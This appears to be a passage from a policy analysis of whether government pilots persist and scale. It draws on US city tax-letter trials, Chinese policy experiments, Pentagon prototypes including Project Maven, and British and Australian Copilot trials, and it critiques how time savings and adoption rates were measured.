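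This also tested scaling, since the mayors heard about other people's trials rather than running their own. More than a year later, beliefs about how well the letters work were about 20% closer to the research figure where the mayor had attended. Tax officials' beliefs had improved too, so the mayors seem to have passed the information on to their staff.

DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of the municipalities that already sent a letter and could still improve it, against 3% elsewhere. This difference would be consistent with the city results, but the 42% figure is very imprecise, and a model without the difference fits the data equally well.

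The 24% comes from work by the economist Michael Kremer and colleagues on Development Innovation Ventures, a fund inside the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Of 41 projects, such as home solar systems and cook stoves, about ten had reached more than a million people. Reaching a million people is a demanding measure of scaling, but it is weak evidence of whether any government learned something. Kremer and Thomas write in *Which Development Innovations Scale?* that a handful of projects seem to account for most of the benefit from such funds. The Center for Global Development, a US think tank, reports Kremer's argument that no single success or failure decides whether the fund was worthwhile.

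Evidence seems to have mattered a great deal in this fund. In an article for the IMF (2024), Kremer reports that 63% of the innovations with earlier randomised trials reached a million people, against 12% of the rest. If those shares describe the same 41 projects, only about ten can have had earlier trials, so the 63% is based on very few cases. The fund's design also favoured evidence. It piloted and tested ideas, then scaled those that proved effective, according to the Center for Global Development's *What US Government Initiative Do All Three 2019 Economics Nobel Winners Like?* (2019). A project with good results could therefore win money to grow, while a city department with good results got a short report and a presentation. Kremer is also not a neutral judge, since he was the fund's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations, as he disclosed in slides for the International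 Economic Association (2023).

DellaVigna and colleagues also note that, in Kremer's study, projects that used an established distribution network were three times as likely to reach wide use as those that had to build one. Using an existing network costs less, so inertia may not be the reason for the difference.

The fund itself is an example of know-how leaving the state. USAID no longer exists, and the fund's former leaders now run a separate organisation outside government, according to The DIV Fund's *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works*. They still know how to choose and test projects, but the US government would have to hire them back or buy their help to use that skill.

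The Indian study comes closest to measuring ability. In a randomised experiment, consultants introduced 38 standard management practices, such as quality control and stock-keeping, at textile firms. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants nine years later. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. Firms most often blamed the dropped practices on managers leaving and directors having too little time.

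The 46% in the comparison is the share of the practices in place after nine years, and the plants may have used some of them before the consultants came. The plant study is still better evidence of persistence than the city study, because it had a control group and because a practice such as quality control needs someone who can do it. Staff departures also played a larger role in its findings than in those of the city trials, perhaps because it is easier to keep using a letter after its author leaves than to keep up a management practice after its manager leaves.

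These were private firms, and even a profit motive does not always seem to preserve useful practices. DellaVigna and colleagues also list a US car rental company where none of ten sites adopted a new way of pricing older cars, and a study of 132 football makers in Pakistan in which only 14% took up a more efficient production method on any scale.

### How far this applies to AI pilots

None of these trials tested AI. The only AI-related study that DellaVigna and colleagues compare evaluated a training course for 301 Pakistani deputy ministers. It measured their support for AI in policy, not whether they used it.

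Letters are simple, whereas an AI tool needs a contract, security approval, a link to the department's records and someone to notice when an update changes its behaviour. An adoption rate of 27% may therefore be optimistic for AI pilots. But inertia could keep some AI tools in use. A department that has signed an annual licence and put the software on every laptop would have to decide to stop using it, so such tools could last for years, even if they performed poorly in their pilot.

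If the finding about existing messages carries over to AI, the pilots most likely to last are those that change a step in work officials already have to do. Software that drafts the notes a probation officer must write after every meeting would be more likely to last than a chatbot that offers residents a new service. A good evaluation may do little to keep the chatbot in use.

A pilot that teaches regulators to test AI models is more like the chatbot or a new letter, because few regulators had a routine for such testing before the recent wave of trials. Cities kept 12% of the new letters. Regulators may be able to improve the odds that testing lasts by adding it to something they already do, such as an inspection or a licence application. This is an argument by analogy, since none of the follow-ups looked at regulators.

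DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that, before choosing what to test, agencies consider whether they have the infrastructure and support to carry on afterwards. This would raise the adoption rate, but it is harder to follow for pilots meant to build new abilities. An agency that only ran pilots it was already equipped to continue would get better at its present tasks and never acquire a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues also suggest spending more on adoption after the trial, which suits new abilities better. For a regulator, this could mean funding a permanent post and assigning the next round of tests before the first round ends.

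## Large pilot programmes in China and the US military

US cities tested one letter at a time, with free outside help. China's central government and the US Department of Defense have run hundreds of pilots as a routine step towards a national policy or a large purchase. Both have a regular way to take a pilot further, which the cities lacked for most of their new messages. Their records show how much that helps, and how a pilot can spread even when officials have drawn the wrong lesson from it.

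### How China tests a policy

Chinese officials call a trial site a *shidian*, or "experimentation point", and describe the method as moving "from point to surface". A ministry in Beijing publishes guidelines for a new policy. Provinces, cities or counties then try it, either because Beijing assigned them or because they volunteered, and each writes its own plan for carrying it out. The ministry may add more places in later waves. It then either issues a document making the policy national or quietly stops adding sites, and it rarely cancels an experiment outright.

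Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied this system by collecting 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned experimentation points or zones. They sorted the documents into 633 experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The average experiment had about 19 sites and lasted a little over two years. The journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), has the same main findings.

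About 54% of the finished experiments became national policy. Carbon trading, for example, began in seven places in 2011 and went national in 2021, while a scheme to insure farmers against catastrophes reached 14 provinces but did not go national. The share falls to 45% if all 633 experiments are counted, including those still under way.

For nearly a third of the experiments, the ministry had published a timetable for national rollout before the trial began. About 62% of these became national policy, compared with 36% of the rest. The experiments with a timetable were partly a way to start carrying out a policy the government already favoured, like some of the English health pilots.

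### Richer places and extra money

The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates national policy, wants trial sites to be "fairly representative". Wang and Yang checked whether they were by comparing income per person in the chosen places and the places left out, in the year before each experiment began. Where a province had picked some of its counties, they compared those counties only with others in the same province.

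In 80.7% of experiments, the trial sites that ministries chose were richer than other areas, compared with about half if they had chosen at random. The gap was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of all experiments, which would happen in only about one in ten if the choice were random.

Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this positive selection to careers and personal connections. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22% higher chance of promotion, but taking part in a failed one did not improve their chances. Cities entered more experiments when their leaders had better promotion prospects. Ministers also favoured provinces where they had worked, which received 28.8% more of the ministry's experiments after the minister took office.

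A more innocent explanation is that poor counties may lack the staff to run a complicated trial, so a rich county could give a clearer test of the policy. Wang and Yang reject this because, they say, simple experiments were slightly less representative than complex ones, but the averages in their own table show the opposite. Their evidence on careers is a better answer because it compares the same city under leaders with different career prospects, and a city's wealth does not change when its leader nears retirement. But that estimate is only weakly significant, so administrative ability probably explains some of the pattern.

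Local leaders also put more money into policies on trial. Wang and Yang matched each experiment to one of six areas of county spending, such as infrastructure or farming. They compared spending in that area with the county's other spending and with the same area in other counties. Each extra experiment raised spending in its area by about 5%, and by more where the leader had good promotion prospects. When the policies went national, the counties that had not taken part in the trials did not raise their spending. The ministries had therefore seen the policies work with extra funding that most of the country would not provide.

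### Whether Beijing corrected for this

A careful ministry could adjust for rich sites and extra spending when it judged the results. Wang and Yang tested this by looking for events that improved a county's results but were unrelated to the policy. If ministries adjusted for such events, the events should not have affected their decisions.

One such event was a windfall from the fees that county governments collect when farmland is converted to other uses. The amount depends partly on terrain and national interest rates. When these factors doubled a trial county's land income, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. Another was a change of local leader during the trial. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points.

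These effects are modest next to an overall rate of about half, so luck did not drive most decisions. The result on leaders could also arise because ambitious newcomers lobby Beijing harder, without producing misleading results. But the evidence as a whole suggests that ministries sometimes credited policies with results that were due to luck.

The gains shrank after rollout, as the economists' theory of scaling predicts. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local growth was 74% smaller in places that joined only at the national stage. A policy that appeared to add one percentage point to growth in the trial would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. This is a rough average, because many policies affect growth at once. They also did not compare China with a country that adopts national policies without trials, and a distorted pilot may still be better than no pilot.

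### A pilot that scales with the wrong lesson

A simple example with invented numbers combines these errors. Suppose a policy raises growth by 1 point in rich counties and lowers it by 0.25 points in poor ones, and that a fifth of counties are rich. The true national effect is

(0.2 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.25) = 0

The ministry runs its pilot in ten counties, eight of them rich. The average effect there is

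(0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.75

Local leaders who hope for promotion add money, which raises growth by another 0.2 points. The ministry sees a gain of 0.95 points, credits all of it to the policy, and adopts the policy nationwide. The average gain then disappears, with rich counties doing better and the other four-fifths doing worse.

This pilot succeeded by most measures. Every county has adopted the policy, officials know how to run it, and the law supports it. But the ministry is wrong about the policy, and it will now struggle to find that out because no county without the policy is left for comparison.

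A real reform came close to this. From 2003 Beijing let some provinces manage their counties directly, without going through the cities in between. The early trial counties were much richer than the others and grew faster under the reform. Later waves added poorer counties, which did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform would have had no net effect if Beijing had extended it nationwide. Beijing instead ended the experiment in 2015, after more than ten waves and over 1,100 counties. Wang and Yang do not establish why, but the later waves provided evidence on poorer counties that was missing from the early ones.

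The same system also leaves a good deal of know-how with individuals. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026), a study of 3.7 million policy documents from 2004 to 2020, found that a policy's adoption rate fell by about 40% when the local politician who had started it moved on. It also tracked officials who moved between cities and found that the official explained five times as much of the variation in policy innovation as the city did. Policies seem to need an advocate to spread to other cities.

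In China, even the habit of experimenting has depended on how it affects officials' careers. Luo and colleagues found that before 2013, officials who introduced more new policies were more likely to be promoted. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and complying quickly with central orders helped careers instead. The number of new central experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had fallen by nearly half by 2020.

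### American defence prototypes

The US Department of Defense set up the Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the armed forces faster. A company responds to a short description of a military problem with a proposal of about five pages or 15 slides. If it wins, it usually has one to two years to build a prototype. The military can then give it a production contract without holding a new competition, so a successful pilot has a legal route into regular use.

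The unit made 450 prototype agreements, worth about $1.7 billion, between the fiscal years 2016 and 2023, according to *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Of these agreements, 62 (14%) led to production. The unit reports a success rate of 51%, but that is the share of projects with at least one completed prototype.

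Neither figure is a fair measure of success. The 51% leaves out projects that never completed a prototype, and it seems to count a project as a success even if only one of its several prototypes went further. The 14% includes agreements too recent to have produced anything, and it counts the losing competitors for a production contract as failures. In one project, two companies finished prototypes of a small undersea drone in 2019, and one won a Navy contract by 2023. That is a success rate of 100% by project and 50% by agreement, but in 2022 both rates would have been zero.

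Funding partly explains the record. The military bodies that wanted the technology paid more than 90% of prototype costs, so most had a reason to see the prototypes through. In five of the six projects that GAO studied closely, early documents named a possible route to production. But officials told GAO that even a prototype that worked well could stall if the responsible office could not find long-term funding.

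The auditors also found that three of the unit's five performance goals, including getting technology to the troops, lacked consistent targets, so nobody could tell whether 62 was a good result. The unit changed its strategy in 2023 and planned to have new measures by February 2024, but it still had none in September 2024.

A production contract is also limited evidence that anything lasted. The Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2022 DIU Transitions Impact Memo* describes transitions as follow-on, multi-year contracts and explains that investors treat them as proof that the military is serious. Such a contract is useful to a start-up seeking capital, but it does not show whether soldiers use the product three years later or whether staff could maintain it without the company.

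The Army's augmented-reality headset shows that a production contract does not guarantee a programme's success. Microsoft won a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. After technical problems, the Army reduced the programme, and by 2025 it was planning a new competition to design and prototype another version, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Any count of prototypes that reached production would include the headset despite these problems.

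The same audit covers the whole department, which spent over $16 billion on prototypes in fiscal 2024 through flexible agreements exempt from the usual purchasing rules. The department does not know how many of these prototypes led to production. Its database records production under the same flexible agreements but does not link ordinary contracts to earlier prototypes. Ordinary contracts seem to be the more common route, since officials chose or planned them for 10 of the 18 weapon projects GAO selected. Staff compiled a list by hand for Congress, reporting 48 ordinary production contracts that had followed prototypes, but only seven entries were correct. Officials had discussed changing the database but did not consider it a priority.

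### Project Maven

Project Maven is the clearest American case of an AI pilot that grew into a permanent programme. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find and track objects in images from drones and satellites. The journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book, based on more than 200 interviews, follows the Marine colonel and the team behind the project. Around 2022 the department began dividing the work among the agency that analyses satellite imagery, the Pentagon's chief AI office and its intelligence staff.

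The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the part of the programme that most people now mean by "Maven". It combines intelligence and sensor data and helps commanders identify targets. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every regional command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

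That month, nine years after the project began, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the system a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes an analyst who called this as permanent a position as a programme can have in the department.

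An official said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and linked the increase to the fighting with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures are evidence of use and speed, but they don't show how often the system was right.

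Maven's history complicates the advice to give every pilot a permanent home early. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop the system grew so fast because it had very little structure, and probably would not have done so as a formal programme. She also said the lack of formal status explained why the armed services had not organised training or enough computing power. Informality may have helped Maven spread but hindered the routines it needed to last. Maven also had senior backing and wartime demand, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary pilot can expect.

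### Who holds the know-how

The armed forces know how to use Maven. Stanley said that his office develops algorithms for the system and that military units then rework their procedures around it. The government therefore holds some of what the project created, namely trained users, changed routines and probably some skill in building models.

Palantir owns the platform, and the military's dependence on the company is growing. *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) describes an Army agreement that merged 75 Palantir contracts into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and a draft memo from August 2026 that set aside up to $244 million more for the company without naming the programmes involved. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the military's main command platform, Palantir would be locked in for a decade.

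Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, Stanley said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This simplifies daily work but leaves the military with fewer alternatives if it wants to stop using Maven.

Computing power is another weak point. The department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it has asked Congress to fund secure ones that the government would own and contractors would run.

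The system also depends on suppliers further down the chain. Maven uses Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and the Pentagon recently declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety guardrails, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Replacing Claude could show how much the government has learned from Maven. It has learned a great deal if the Pentagon's own staff can choose, test and install the replacement, but mostly how to work with a supplier if only Palantir can. Outsiders may never find out, because the Pentagon cited operational security in declining to answer DefenseScoop's questions about the handover between its offices.

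### What "scaled" means in each record

The Chinese and American rates are not directly comparable with the 27% from US cities, because each answers a different question.

| Record | What it counts | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Finished experiments that a central ministry had backed | A central document makes the policy national | About 54% |
| Defense Innovation Unit, by project | Projects with a completed prototype | A production contract | 51% |
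| Defense Innovation Unit, by agreement | All prototype agreements, 2016–2023 | A production contract | 14% |
| US cities | All completed trials | The same department used the message afterwards | 27% |

The first difference is the stage at which projects are counted. The Chinese record includes only experiments that a ministry has endorsed, so it omits the many local attempts that never reached Beijing. The 51% defence figure covers only projects in which a company has finished a prototype. The city figure covers every completed trial.

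Success also means something different in each case. The city rate roughly measures persistence. The Chinese record shows whether other places had to adopt a policy, which is scaling, and the original sites might have lost interest by then. A defence contract is a decision to buy, often made several years after a single prototype, and can commit the government to spending millions of dollars.

A high extension rate is not necessarily good, either. A government that extended every pilot would have a rate of 100% but would have learned nothing from them. Chinese ministries seem to have adopted some policies because the trials made those policies look more effective than they were.

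The figures are closer together when the count starts earlier. Luo and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the policy ideas that began locally in China reached a national pilot or directive, so less than a quarter can have become national policy after a trial. The city rate is 20% when abandoned trials are included, and the defence rate is 14% of all agreements. The similarity is probably a coincidence. None of these figures measures how many of the adopted policies and products are still in use.

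## What governments measured in their own AI trials, surveys and audits

These records don't cover the AI pilots that most civil servants have come across, in which a department gives office staff an AI assistant for a few months. Governments have studied several of these trials in detail, and mostly measured how many minutes users said they saved. Surveys and audits add a little about what happened later.

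### The British Copilot trial

The largest trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. GDS gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. Copilot drafts, summarises and searches inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. None of the organisations had previously tried it with more than 300 people.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports a headline saving of 26 minutes per person per day, or about 13 working days a year. The figure comes from one survey question near the end of the trial, in which users estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by picking a range, from under five minutes to over an hour. GDS averaged the answers, using the midpoint of each range and 60 minutes for the top one, and had no comparison group.

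The 7,115 people who answered the survey were 36% of licence holders, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them said they had not used it at all, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders did not use it in a typical month. If everyone who did not answer saved no time, the average saving would be about nine minutes. The true figure is probably between 9 and 26 minutes, provided that respondents judged their own savings correctly.

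The Government Digital Service acknowledged that it could not tell how people had spent the time they saved, and advised readers to compare the self-reported savings with other research. A minister was bolder in a written statement on 2 June 2025, calling the method robust and the findings "eye-opening" (UK Parliament, 2025).

Microsoft, which sold the licences, is the main source on what happened to them. It reports that nine of the 12 departments kept theirs and that the government later expanded to 31,000. Horton (2025), in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, reports that HMRC, the tax authority, began with 32,000 licences in October 2025 and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot led it to project savings of two million hours a year. Across 50,000 people that is 40 hours each, or about 11 minutes per working day.

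Tax workers in the cross-government trial also reported saving eleven minutes, the smallest saving of any group, according to Microsoft. The largest buyer therefore seems to be a department whose core staff had gained the least. HMRC may still have made a sound purchase if the reported savings are real. But the pattern is similar to that in the US cities, where the strength of a result had little effect on whether the city kept the message.

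HMRC staff must take a 90-minute course before they receive a licence. GDS had concluded from the trial that training was essential, so that finding may have become routine practice.

### Two departments that checked further

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences. It gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (DBT, 2025) relied mainly on a diary. For one week in November, licence holders logged each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

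Unlike GDS, DBT counted time as lost if someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available. These corrections cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on each generated image into a loss of half an hour.

DBT received only 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers. Roughly 35% of the volunteers returned one, compared with 18% of the people drawn at random. The random draw was a good way to reduce positive selection, but that group's low response rate removed much of the benefit. DBT found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, though with about 54 diaries from the random group it could easily have missed a real difference.

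DBT also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst then scored the work without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
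| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

Each figure comes from two or three people, so one slow reader could skew it considerably. The result for the slides is still a useful warning against measuring only time, because Copilot users finished them in a little over half the time but made many more mistakes.

DBT's best-known conclusion is that it found no robust evidence that the time savings were raising productivity. It said it had collected little data on this because it had not been a key aim. The six colleagues without licences who gave evidence had not noticed the Copilot users getting more done.

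The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), another of the 12 organisations, did have a large comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared how long 1,716 of the 3,549 licence holders and 2,535 staff without licences said they spent each day on eight common tasks. After adjusting for differences such as grade, age and type of job, the department concluded that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

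That estimate depends heavily on adjusting for people's interest in AI. The saving is 10 minutes with no adjustments, 11 after adjusting for people's jobs and backgrounds, and 19 after also adjusting for their interest in AI. The department says people who are keen on AI would otherwise spend longer on these tasks, which hides part of the saving. However, it asked about interest in AI only after users had had Copilot for months. The trial may have changed their answers, in which case the adjustment could add as much error as it removes.

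The 19-minute figure is the average of eight separate estimates, one per task, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information. Someone who did all eight tasks would save the sum, 155 minutes a day. Few users can have saved that much, since only 30% said they saved more than an hour. Part of the gap between the groups probably comes from differences between the people who sought a licence and those who did not.

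*Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026), an article for the British think tank Re:State, compares the three results. GDS found a saving of 26 minutes, DWP found 19, and DBT found no conclusive gain in productivity. Hill infers that the way a department introduces a tool must matter a great deal. That may be true, but these figures are poor evidence for it, because GDS's 26 minutes is a total for the day, while DWP's 19 is an average per task.

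The time saving calculated from DBT's diaries is similar to GDS's. Multiplying the corrected saving for each type of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries, then dividing by 300 people, gives about two hours a week, or 25 minutes per working day. DBT differed from GDS mainly in asking whether the time saved had any further effect.

After its pilot, DBT took the licences back, and some users found it hard to readjust, especially those with disabilities. Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had promised a cost-benefit analysis in *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, but DBT was still assessing value for money in September 2025, nine months after the pilot, according to *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025). DWP gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, although it had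 trialled only the paid version, which can search the department's own documents. It published its evaluation nine months after the rollout.

Formal training seems to have had little effect at DWP or DBT. Most DWP users interviewed could not remember a training session, and 89% of survey respondents had taught themselves by trying things out. At DBT, people who had spent at least two hours learning on their own were more satisfied with Copilot, though they may have practised more because they already liked it. Attending the department's sessions made almost no measurable difference to satisfaction. HMRC's compulsory course looks more like those sessions than like learning on one's own.

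### Coding assistants

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reported larger time savings from its trial of AI coding assistants, which suggest, complete and correct code as an engineer types. Users reported saving 56 minutes per working day, or 28 days a year, according to *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025). GDS surveyed users at the start, middle and end of the trial.

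*Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) lists several weaknesses acknowledged in the official report. GDS did not track individuals from one survey to the next, which made it hard to compare productivity over time. People may also have counted the same saved minutes under more than one task and been optimistic in their estimates.

Take-up was also lower than planned. GDS made 2,500 licences available and distributed 1,900, but engineers redeemed only about 1,270, according to the government press notice *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. GDS knows least about the engineers who never started, some of whom may have tried such tools before and disliked them.

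Only 39% of users in the same survey thought their productivity would fall if they lost the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the reported saving of 56 minutes. In the Copilot trial, 63% thought so, although users reported saving less than half as much time. The engineers may have expected to find another assistant easily, or one of the two questions may be a poor guide to productivity.

One figure from the trial bears on skill. Engineers used only 15% of the AI-written code without editing it. The government took this as a sign that they were checking it properly, though it could also mean that much of the code was poor. Either way, the engineers could tell good code from poor code, and a department needs people who can do that whichever product it buys.

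GDS trained and supported users during the trial. It then published the results to help departments write business cases, and left the decision to each department. The trial's lasting effects therefore depend on more than 50 organisations, and a central report on time savings cannot show them.

### Australia's before-and-after surveys

Australia's federal government ran a six-month Copilot trial whose design was better in one respect, because the agency in charge surveyed participants both before they started and at the end. More than 2,000 people from over 50 agencies contributed, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*.

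The first survey drew 1,556 replies and the second 831. People who have lost interest in a tool are less likely to complete another survey about it, so the second group was probably more positive than the first. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* explains that participants had also nominated themselves, and that several agencies ran their own evaluations instead of joining the central one.

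The government's record of what followed is thin. In 2026 a senator asked all 1,386 Australian federal bodies about their AI subscriptions, and iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* added up the answers. The first 67 bodies to reply, which include some of the largest, held about 29,000 paid Copilot licences, more than 7,000 of them at the foreign ministry. Many details in the replies were missing from the AI transparency statements that agencies have to publish.

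The government clearly kept using Copilot after the trial, but it is less clear that it learned how to choose an AI tool. iTnews points out that Microsoft received a government-wide trial and its competitors did not. The use it found of other products was much smaller, such as a pilot at the Digital Transformation Agency itself with eight Gemini and nine Claude licences. One focus group participant in the Copilot trial worried about depending on a single supplier. A central trial of one product can make it the default before anyone has compared it with the alternatives.

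### Learning to evaluate AI tools

The trials may have strengthened the ability to check a supplier's claims, which none of the surveys measured. DBT has a standing team of social researchers, statisticians and economists who evaluate digital services. The team agreed on a standard way to handle extreme answers about time savings and used it in other AI evaluations too. It also planned to compare Copilot with DBT's version of the Redbox chatbot. These routines can continue after any one licence ends.

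In DWP, three of the department's own economists and social researchers wrote the evaluation. They settled their analysis plan before collecting data and corrected for the number of tests they ran, which reduces the risk of mistaking luck for an effect. They had finished their surveys by March 2025, before either GDS or DBT had published its findings, so they did not simply copy the comparison group from an earlier trial's lessons. (They did have advice from a professor at Exeter and from the government's Evaluation Task Force.)

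Australia relied more on outside help. The Digital Transformation Agency designed the surveys with a government evaluation centre, but the consultancy Nous finalised the evaluation plan and did much of the remaining work, including focus groups and interviews, according to the agency's *Appendix B*. So more of the evaluation experience may have left with the consultants.

British departments employed evaluators long before Copilot, so the pilots don't account for all of this skill. But the AI trials gave them practice evaluating a new kind of product, which is closer to oversight than using Copilot to write emails.

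### Surveys of departments and of staff

The usual baseline for AI use in British government comes from the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament. In March 2024 it found that few government bodies were using AI but 70% were piloting or planning to use it, as the Committee of Public Accounts reported. The same share said that difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier.

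The 70% figure combines bodies that were running a pilot with bodies that only intended to, and it does not identify the pilots. It therefore cannot show how many of the 2024 pilots entered regular use. The Pentagon's records also do not show how many of its prototypes entered regular use.

The National Audit Office (NAO) returned to the subject in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which offers questions for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. The questions cover the right topics, including how a body will decide whether to stop, scale or redesign a pilot, whether it has a plan to keep critical skills, and whether it is guarding against the loss of "corporate memory". The NAO also expects some pilots to fail and wants departments to pass on what they learn from them. But the guide does not report how many bodies could answer these questions well.

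In Re:State's 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% (about 18% of all respondents) had at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. These staff are practising on real work, but their employer cannot see what they learn and loses it when they leave. Hill adds that HMRC's first chief AI officer admitted being unable to track what the department was using.

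The survey shows that staff can become more skilled in using AI without a pilot, so departments may not need pilots to introduce them to it. Hill's article accompanies a paper supported by Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services and would benefit from the larger programmes the paper recommends. This is a reason for more caution about the recommendations than about the survey figures.

### What followed an audit

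The Public Accounts Committee questioned officials using the NAO's work and published its report in March 2025. It found no systematic way for departments to share what they had learned from pilots. It recommended that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which now runs GDS, set one up and explain how it would choose products to scale. The committee also made recommendations on old computer systems, skills, purchasing and leadership.

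In May 2026 Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, wrote to the committee about progress. Beyond the Vote, a website that follows parliamentary business, includes six recommendations in its summary, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

| What the committee asked for | Original date | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost of outdated systems, and of not fixing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
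| Track the money for fixing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Explain how reforms will close the digital skills gap | March 2026 | Completed on 11 May 2026 |
| Set out how government will buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Report progress on AI in annual reports, and put digital leaders on boards | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Consider placing people with digital and purchasing skills at senior level in each department | June 2026 | December 2026 |

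The recommendation on pilots is not in the list. DSIT may already have reported it as finished, or its date may not have changed.

The only completed recommendation is the one on skills. It had asked for little more than a letter explaining the government's plans, so the government could complete it while its skills shortage continued. DSIT sent an update in May and marked the recommendation complete. The committee's chair wrote again about the inquiry on 15 June (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary*, 2026), and DSIT sent another letter on the same recommendation in July (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026).

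DSIT told the committee that departments could now buy AI from 598 suppliers through one purchasing system. This gives departments more choice, but each still needs someone who can judge the products.

Mian attributed the delays partly to the time needed to get enough staff and funding, and partly to changes in strategy and organisation. The reorganisation involved moving three digital units, including the one that builds AI prototypes, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Ministerial oversight moved in September 2024, and budgets and staff were to follow in April and June 2025. Sarah Munby, then head of DSIT, told the committee that something is also lost in any such change. Her successor was answering the letters by the time the deadlines slipped.

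This supports Pollitt's argument that constant reorganisation weakens institutional memory, but the same hearing contains a counterexample. Cat Little, the head of the Cabinet Office, said the team managing the move had gone back to a 2010 NAO report on earlier reorganisations. Officials were still using its lessons 15 years later, probably because governments reorganise often enough to need them.

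### Why minutes and counts are poor measures of capacity

Time savings depend on the AI tool as well as the person using it. When DBT withdrew its Copilot licences, the savings ended, and the department kept only what its users and evaluators had learned. A department that keeps its licences keeps the savings, but it may be no better at choosing, testing or replacing the tool.

The minutes saved may not make the department faster. The National Audit Office points out that speeding up one step does little when the work then has to wait for approval. To use invented numbers, if a briefing took six hours to draft and five working days to approve, saving two hours with Copilot would cut drafting time by a third but deliver the briefing only about 5% sooner. Small savings are also hard to combine into a useful block of time. Some DBT staff used the time they saved for strategic work, others for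 training or a lunchtime walk.

A count of AI uses has a different weakness, because it treats very different projects as equal. Buying a chatbot adds one to a department's total, and so does having its own engineers build a tool they can maintain, though only the second necessarily adds much technical skill. The total may also fall as staff become more capable, for example when a department replaces three overlapping tools with one.

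Most of these exercises could have measured more at modest cost. DWP handed out licences first come, first served, but a lottery among the applicants would have given it a fair comparison group. DBT already had a random draw, so it could have tracked the people selected and a matching group who were not. Both departments could have compared records they already kept, such as letters answered or cases closed, from before and after the trial.

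The coding trial was well suited to testing dependence on a supplier because it used two competing products. GDS could have asked some teams to switch products halfway through and measured how long they took to recover their speed. Six months later, it could also have asked engineers to repair, without the assistant, code they had written with it.

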